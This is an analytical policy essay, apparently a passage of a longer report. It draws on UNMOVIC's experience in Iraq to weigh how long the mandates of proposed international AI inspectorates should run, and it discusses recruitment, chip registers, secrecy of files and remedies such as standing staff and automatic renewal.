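*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, came out of an April 2026 research event on arms control and AI and also proposes a new organisation. Its inspectors would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and visit sites when something looked wrong. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues at the same event, recommends starting with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories, and building an international inspectorate later. *Domestic frontier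 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would leave most testing of the largest models to the AI safety institutes that several governments already run.

| Proposal | Who would inspect | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Call published by Finland's president | An institution that UN members would design | Not stated |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | A new organisation modelled on the OPCW, which has about 100 inspectors | Not stated |
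| Chennery and colleagues | Governments first, an international inspectorate later | Not stated |
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body, whose head would serve four years, renewable once, alongside American and Chinese inspectors | Unlimited, but a party could leave with 12 months' notice |

None of the four includes an expiry date. The draft treaty's article on withdrawal and duration covers in detail what would happen to a departing country's chips, but not what would happen to the technical body's staff or files if the whole agreement collapsed.

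### Expiry, abolition and loss of access

A mandate can be short because it has an expiry date, because those who granted it later end it, or because the inspectors lose access while it is still in force. UNMOVIC's mandate had no expiry date. The Council ended it in 2007, but by then UNMOVIC had spent most of its existence without access to Iraq.

Two other UN bodies did have expiry dates. The Joint Investigative Mechanism for Syria closed after about two years, when Russia vetoed further extensions in October and November 2017. A panel of experts monitored UN sanctions on North Korea under a mandate that the Council renewed every year from 2010, until Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024. The panel closed at the end of April, and eleven governments later formed their own monitoring team, which has no UN mandate. If both mandates had been open-ended, Russia would have needed nine votes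 to close either body, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed the closure.

UNMOVIC lost access to Iraq even though its mandate was open-ended. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also has unlimited duration, but its inspectors could still be denied access. They could search a suspected secret site only if every member of the executive council agreed, so the United States and China could each block a search of its own territory, a power Iraq never had. The two countries could also reject individual inspectors. The treaty would allow at most 20 of these searches a year in any one country, while UNMOVIC visited 88 new sites in less than four months.

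These limits exist because neither government is likely to sign a treaty that lets the other send inspectors into any building it likes. Both governments would also keep using their own intelligence agencies, and the inspectors would have continuous access to the declared data centres. But a government could still obstruct the inspectors by withholding its consent while leaving the treaty in force.

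### UNMOVIC's 2,751 days

UNMOVIC's mandate lasted 2,751 days, about seven and a half years, but its inspectors worked in Iraq for only 111 of them:

| Period | Dates | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before inspections | 17 December 1999 to 27 November 2002 | 1,076 | 39% |
| Inspections | 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003 | 111 | 4% |
| After withdrawal | 18 March 2003 to 29 June 2007 | 1,564 | 57% |

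Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The 1,076 days before UNMOVIC's inspections began are about 35 months, or one and a half to six of these cycles. An AI inspectorate that trained its staff and then waited that long could arrive with methods for systems that developers no longer used. The period between UNMOVIC's withdrawal and its closure would cover two to eight and a half cycles.

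UNMOVIC could wait without its expertise becoming outdated because the weapons it looked for changed slowly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, since the weapons have not fundamentally changed. When Sellström went to Syria in 2013, he could use what he had learned in Iraq in the 1990s. Someone who returned to inspecting AI after fifteen years would still know how to conduct an interview, but not much about the technology.

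An AI body would take less time to get started than this comparison suggests. UNMOVIC waited mostly because Iraq refused to let inspectors in, and it could have begun work at reduced strength after about a year. But even a year's delay would last between half a cycle and two cycles, and a one-year mandate might expire just as the body became useful. The Syrian investigation, which was slow to start, had roughly this problem.

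An AI verification body would also need more than UNMOVIC's 111 days of inspections for its first task. Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to find all their larger groups of AI chips, move them to declared sites and submit a register. A body that had only 111 days would leave nine days before the registers were due.

### Hiring people the industry also wants

UNMOVIC struggled to find people who had made nerve agents or filled warheads, but few private employers were competing for them. People qualified to inspect AI would have much better offers from industry. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

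Paying 100 experts $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, compared with $13 million if they were paid at the top of the inspectors' range. Governments could afford the extra $37 million if they thought verification important, since UNMOVIC's budget for its year of inspections was about $80 million. But an organisation that used ordinary UN pay scales could not offer such salaries.

A short mandate makes recruitment harder. Engineers who might take a large pay cut for a secure and interesting job have less reason to take one for a job that could disappear within a year. Their next employer would also probably be one of the companies they were inspecting, which would give them a conflict of interest similar to that of UNSCOM's borrowed experts.

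An AI inspectorate could keep a roster of outside experts, as UNMOVIC did, but many of the best AI experts work for the companies that a treaty would cover. UNMOVIC did not have this problem, because its experts did not have regular jobs in Iraqi weapons factories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. University researchers and former employees could fill some of the gap, though their knowledge of current methods would soon be out of date.

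Short contracts could attract some people who would never become career inspectors. An engineer might take a year's leave to do the work, particularly if the employer held the job open. The body would gain current knowledge but be less independent. Appointments need not be very long, but the OPCW already loses experienced people because its staff must leave after seven years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A mandate of one or two years would presumably make such losses worse.

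Hardware engineers can check serial numbers, power supplies and network cables, so that work doesn't require AI researchers, who are scarce. Scher and colleagues count roughly a million employees at the main chip and equipment companies, although only a small share of them are core technical staff. A short-lived body could probably recruit enough people to count chips, but it would have more trouble finding people who could read a company's training code and recognise a forbidden technique.

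### The baseline

UNMOVIC spent about seven of its sixteen weeks in Iraq re-establishing its baseline. An AI inspectorate would depend on a baseline even more. Under the draft treaty, governments would update their registers of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The rules would apply to any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.

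If inspectors lost access for as long as UNMOVIC did after its withdrawal, they would miss 17 of these updates. Owners could use that time to move chips to undeclared buildings, and chips are much easier to hide than a fermenter. When the inspectors returned, they would find some chips missing, and the owners would say they had sold, scrapped or lost them. Some of these explanations would be true, but the inspectors would be unable to tell a hidden stock from a badly recorded disposal, as UNMOVIC was with Iraq's missing anthrax.

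To prevent this, the draft treaty counts broken chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction, a rule that works only if there are inspectors.

AI inspectors would have one advantage. A few companies make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a new inspectorate could compare the manufacturers' records with what it found in data centres. Those records should give a firmer total than UNSCOM's estimates of Iraqi anthrax, although they would not show where any missing chips had gone.

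It would be unwise to rely on newer chips to limit the damage from a long gap. They would gradually make old chips less important, but Scher and colleagues expect developers to keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing, so a forgotten store of old chips could become more useful with time.

### Secrets after closure

An AI inspectorate could leave behind material even more sensitive than UNMOVIC's instructions for making weapons. Under the draft treaty, developers would report the code and data for each monitored training run and, on request, give the technical body saved copies of the model, including the finished version. Anyone with suitable computers could run a stolen model as it is, whereas making VX from a stolen recipe takes a skilled chemist.

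The register of chips would be sensitive too. It would list the location of every large data centre in the participating countries, and the treaty would allow governments to attack data centres as a last resort.

Scher and colleagues include some safeguards that would bar inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a training facility, and would let them review code and data there rather than keep copies. An inspectorate that stores less leaves less material behind, but also less evidence for anyone who later wants to check its conclusions. The UN's destruction of UNSCOM's camera tapes created the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

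The draft treaty also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, the reverse of Blix's one-way rule on intelligence. Full sharing would reassure the two main parties, and both would keep copies if the body closed. But each government would then have a detailed account of its rival's AI industry, with no treaty to restrict how it used the information. Other countries and their companies might reasonably hesitate to open their data centres on those terms.

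Fixed periods of secrecy would suit AI files badly. A company's training method might have little commercial value after two years, while the weaknesses of a widely used security system could stay dangerous for longer. Someone who understands the files has to decide how long each should stay secret, and UNMOVIC's experience suggests doing this before the staff leave. Inspectors also know much that is not in any file. Each closure would send them back to the job market with knowledge of several competing companies, and short mandates would make closures more frequent.

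### Unfinished findings

A short mandate works for disputes like the one over the Al Samoud 2 missile, which UNMOVIC settled in about five weeks, but not for questions like the missing anthrax, which was still unresolved when UNMOVIC closed.

An inspector could quickly establish whether a data centre contained more chips than its owner had declared. It would be harder to show that a company had not done a forbidden training run the previous year, because the company would control most of the records. No inspector can yet establish everything a model can do, and the United Nations considers the techniques for examining models inadequate for verification. If governments asked a one-year body to establish what a model can do, they should expect it to close without an answer.

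The draft treaty sets deadlines that would speed up the procedure. A government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Once the executive council had approved a search, the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But Iraq also gave inspectors prompt access to most sites in 2002–2003, and UNMOVIC still could not resolve all its questions.

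If a body closes before finishing its findings, governments can claim what they like. The Council did little harm by closing UNMOVIC without a finding on Iraq's weapons, because by 2007 almost nobody believed that Iraq had a hidden arsenal. An unresolved accusation that China or the United States had secretly trained a forbidden model would be far more dangerous, because the accuser might decide that it had to train one too.

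### Waiting the inspectors out

Iraq and then the United States kept UNMOVIC out for years and suffered little for it. A company or government can hold off AI inspectors more easily if it knows when their mandate ends. It could dispute their right to see a particular building, hand over incomplete records or postpone a forbidden project until the rules expired. Waiting would normally put an AI company behind its rivals, but if the same rules held them back too, it would lose little, and all of them might resume on the same day.

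Under the draft treaty, a developer could not start a medium-sized training run until American and Chinese inspectors had approved it in writing, so keeping the inspectors out would stop the developer's own work. Companies would have a strong interest in getting the inspectorate's mandate renewed if the treaty kept this requirement in force after the mandate expired, but they would have an interest in seeing the inspectorate close if the requirement ended with it.

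This would work only for developers who obey the rules. It would not affect a government running a secret project in an undeclared building, because that government would want inspectors to stay away. To detect such projects, the draft treaty relies on intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom governments would have to offer asylum. UNMOVIC could not offer Iraqi scientists similar protection.

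### What the war cost and what closure cost

UNMOVIC had already suffered much of this damage before the Council abolished it:

| Cost | From war and loss of access | From closure in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About a tenth of the headquarters staff had left by 2004 | The rest dispersed, and nobody took over the roster |
| Baseline | UNMOVIC lost track of more than 7,900 dual-use items | Satellite monitoring stopped |
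| Secrets | Little direct effect | The UN sealed most of the archive until at least 2038 |
| Findings | Inspections stopped with twelve key tasks open | The Council gave up the chance of a written final report |
| Waiting out | Iraq and then the United States kept inspectors away | None |

UNMOVIC's mandate was in force when the losses in the middle column occurred, so a longer one would not have prevented them. The closure did most harm to UNMOVIC's archive, its roster and the people who understood both, all of which it still had in 2007. The Council could have protected all three without keeping UNMOVIC open.

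Replacing UNSCOM did more harm in one respect, because most of its professional staff left before UNMOVIC began recruiting. A similar gap between two AI inspectorates could do more damage than the closure of either.

War is possible under an AI agreement too. The draft treaty would permit sabotage and military strikes against a country that was trying to build superintelligence, if other measures had failed or there was no time for them. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, as a precedent. But that bombing also ended the Council's inspections in Iraq for almost four years. A strike on a data centre might still be justified if the danger was as great as Scher and colleagues believe, but inspectors would probably not be able to return soon afterwards.

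### The case for a short mandate

Governments that would refuse a permanent inspectorate might accept a temporary one. A one- or two-year trial would let them see whether inspectors could protect commercial secrets before they committed themselves. The United States and China have not signed even the September call to explore creating an institution. If they would accept only a short mandate, it would be better than an unlimited one.

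An expiry date would also have forced the Council to decide what UNMOVIC was for. In May 2003 the Council said it intended to review the mandate, but it took 1,499 days to do so, while Iraq paid for inspectors who could not inspect anything. With an annual renewal, the United States would have had to argue openly for closing UNMOVIC, and UNMOVIC's supporters would have had to decide how much they cared about keeping it. The supporters might well have lost, but a vote in 2004 would have come when the roster was larger and the inspectors' information much fresher than in 2007.

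Another argument for an end date is the power an AI inspectorate would hold. It could stop a company's training run, read its code and learn where its chips were. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think it smaller than the risk on the present course. Companies and smaller countries would have reason to want the arrangement to end on a set date unless its backers could justify it again.

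The most common reason for wanting temporary rules is that AI changes quickly. A limit on the calculations in a training run may become too loose as developers learn to do more with the same amount of computing, or too strict if the danger proves smaller than expected. The draft treaty provides for a review conference every three years, which is longer than the cycles of six months to two years that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval between conferences may need to be shorter.

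This last argument supports short-lived rules rather than a short-lived organisation. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could tighten a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. Inspectors who had worked under the old threshold would stay on to apply the new one.

A treaty with no end date may not last either. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The four highest scores went to three treaties between Washington and Moscow (START I, New START and the INF Treaty) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. None of the four still operates as its negotiators intended. The paper attributes strong verification largely to political conditions and warns that these may not persist. If this is right, governments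 should plan for an AI agreement to end, whatever its text says about duration.

The INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles in 1987, gave its inspectors a longer fixed term. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, when the banned missiles were long gone, but the treaty had no end date. In 2019 the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of a violation. The two governments had to argue about the evidence without any inspection rights under the treaty, though inspectors at one factory might not have detected a new missile that Russia was developing elsewhere.

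Thirteen years was enough to verify the destruction of existing missiles, but not to stop someone building new ones later. AI verification is much more like the second task, because an agreement to limit training would have to hold for as long as anyone could break it. A short mandate is therefore easier to defend for a pilot project or a specific investigation than for monitoring.

### Remedies

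Governments could reduce most of these costs without agreeing to a permanent inspectorate:

| Remedy | What it would protect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A standing core staff | Expertise and knowledge of the baseline | Skills go out of date if there is nothing to inspect |
| Funding for several years, paid in advance | Recruitment, and independence from any one government | Governments dislike paying for work that may never happen |
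| A named heir for files and experts | Records, methods and the roster | Rival governments have to trust the heir |
| A guaranteed closing period and final report | Unfinished findings | Inspectors without access may have little to add |
| Automatic renewal unless members vote to close | Continuity, and protection from a single veto | An idle body can survive for years |

UNMOVIC kept 50 to 60 people in New York for about $12 million a year, so a standing core need not be expensive. But its staff gradually left when they had no inspections to carry out. An AI body would need to give its core staff regular work to retain them and keep their knowledge of AI current. They could test models with the companies' consent or practise at data centres that governments had volunteered.

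Under the draft treaty, the members of the executive council would pay for the technical body and have to agree on its budget unanimously, so either the United States or China could block its funding without leaving the agreement. A rule that the previous year's budget continues until the members agree on a new one would remove most of that threat. Findlay's idea of an endowment would go further, but at the 4 per cent return he assumed, $50 million a year for 100 well-paid experts would require $1.25 billion. A fund covering the next two or three years is more realistic, and would also let the body offer contracts of that length.

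The inspectorate would probably need several successors. Naming them takes almost no effort and is much easier before a crisis than after one. The network of government AI safety institutes could take over the training courses, testing methods and list of experts. It should not receive companies' secrets, because each institute belongs to a government that might want to use them. The inspectorate could return those files to their owners or destroy them, and leave a sealed record of its findings with the UN. It would have to delete its copies of AI models before the technical staff left, preferably with representatives of the owners watching.

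A closing period would help inspectors deal with their files and findings. UNMOVIC's mandate ended on the day the Council voted. A treaty could instead give inspectors six months' notice, keep their legal powers in force during that time, and require them to publish what they had and had not established. At UNMOVIC's final rate of spending, six months would cost less than $6 million.

For a body under the Security Council, the rule for renewal matters more than any of these. Any permanent member can veto the renewal of a mandate that has an expiry date, or the closure of one that does not. A sensible compromise would be a compulsory review every year or two, after which the mandate would continue unless the members voted to end it. This would force regular debate, as an expiry date does, without letting any one permanent member end inspections alone. Russia's vetoes in 2017 and 2024 suggest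 that the countries most likely to face inspection, and their allies, would resist this.

None of these remedies would get inspectors into a building against a powerful government's will. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have been reluctant to request one when the suspected country has a powerful ally. They would also have the organisation collect data on electricity and chip exports continuously, so that it would still have some information if a country refused to admit inspectors. But these data would have much the same limits as UNMOVIC's satellite images. Electricity records could show that a data centre was running at full power, but inspectors would have to go inside to find out what it was training.
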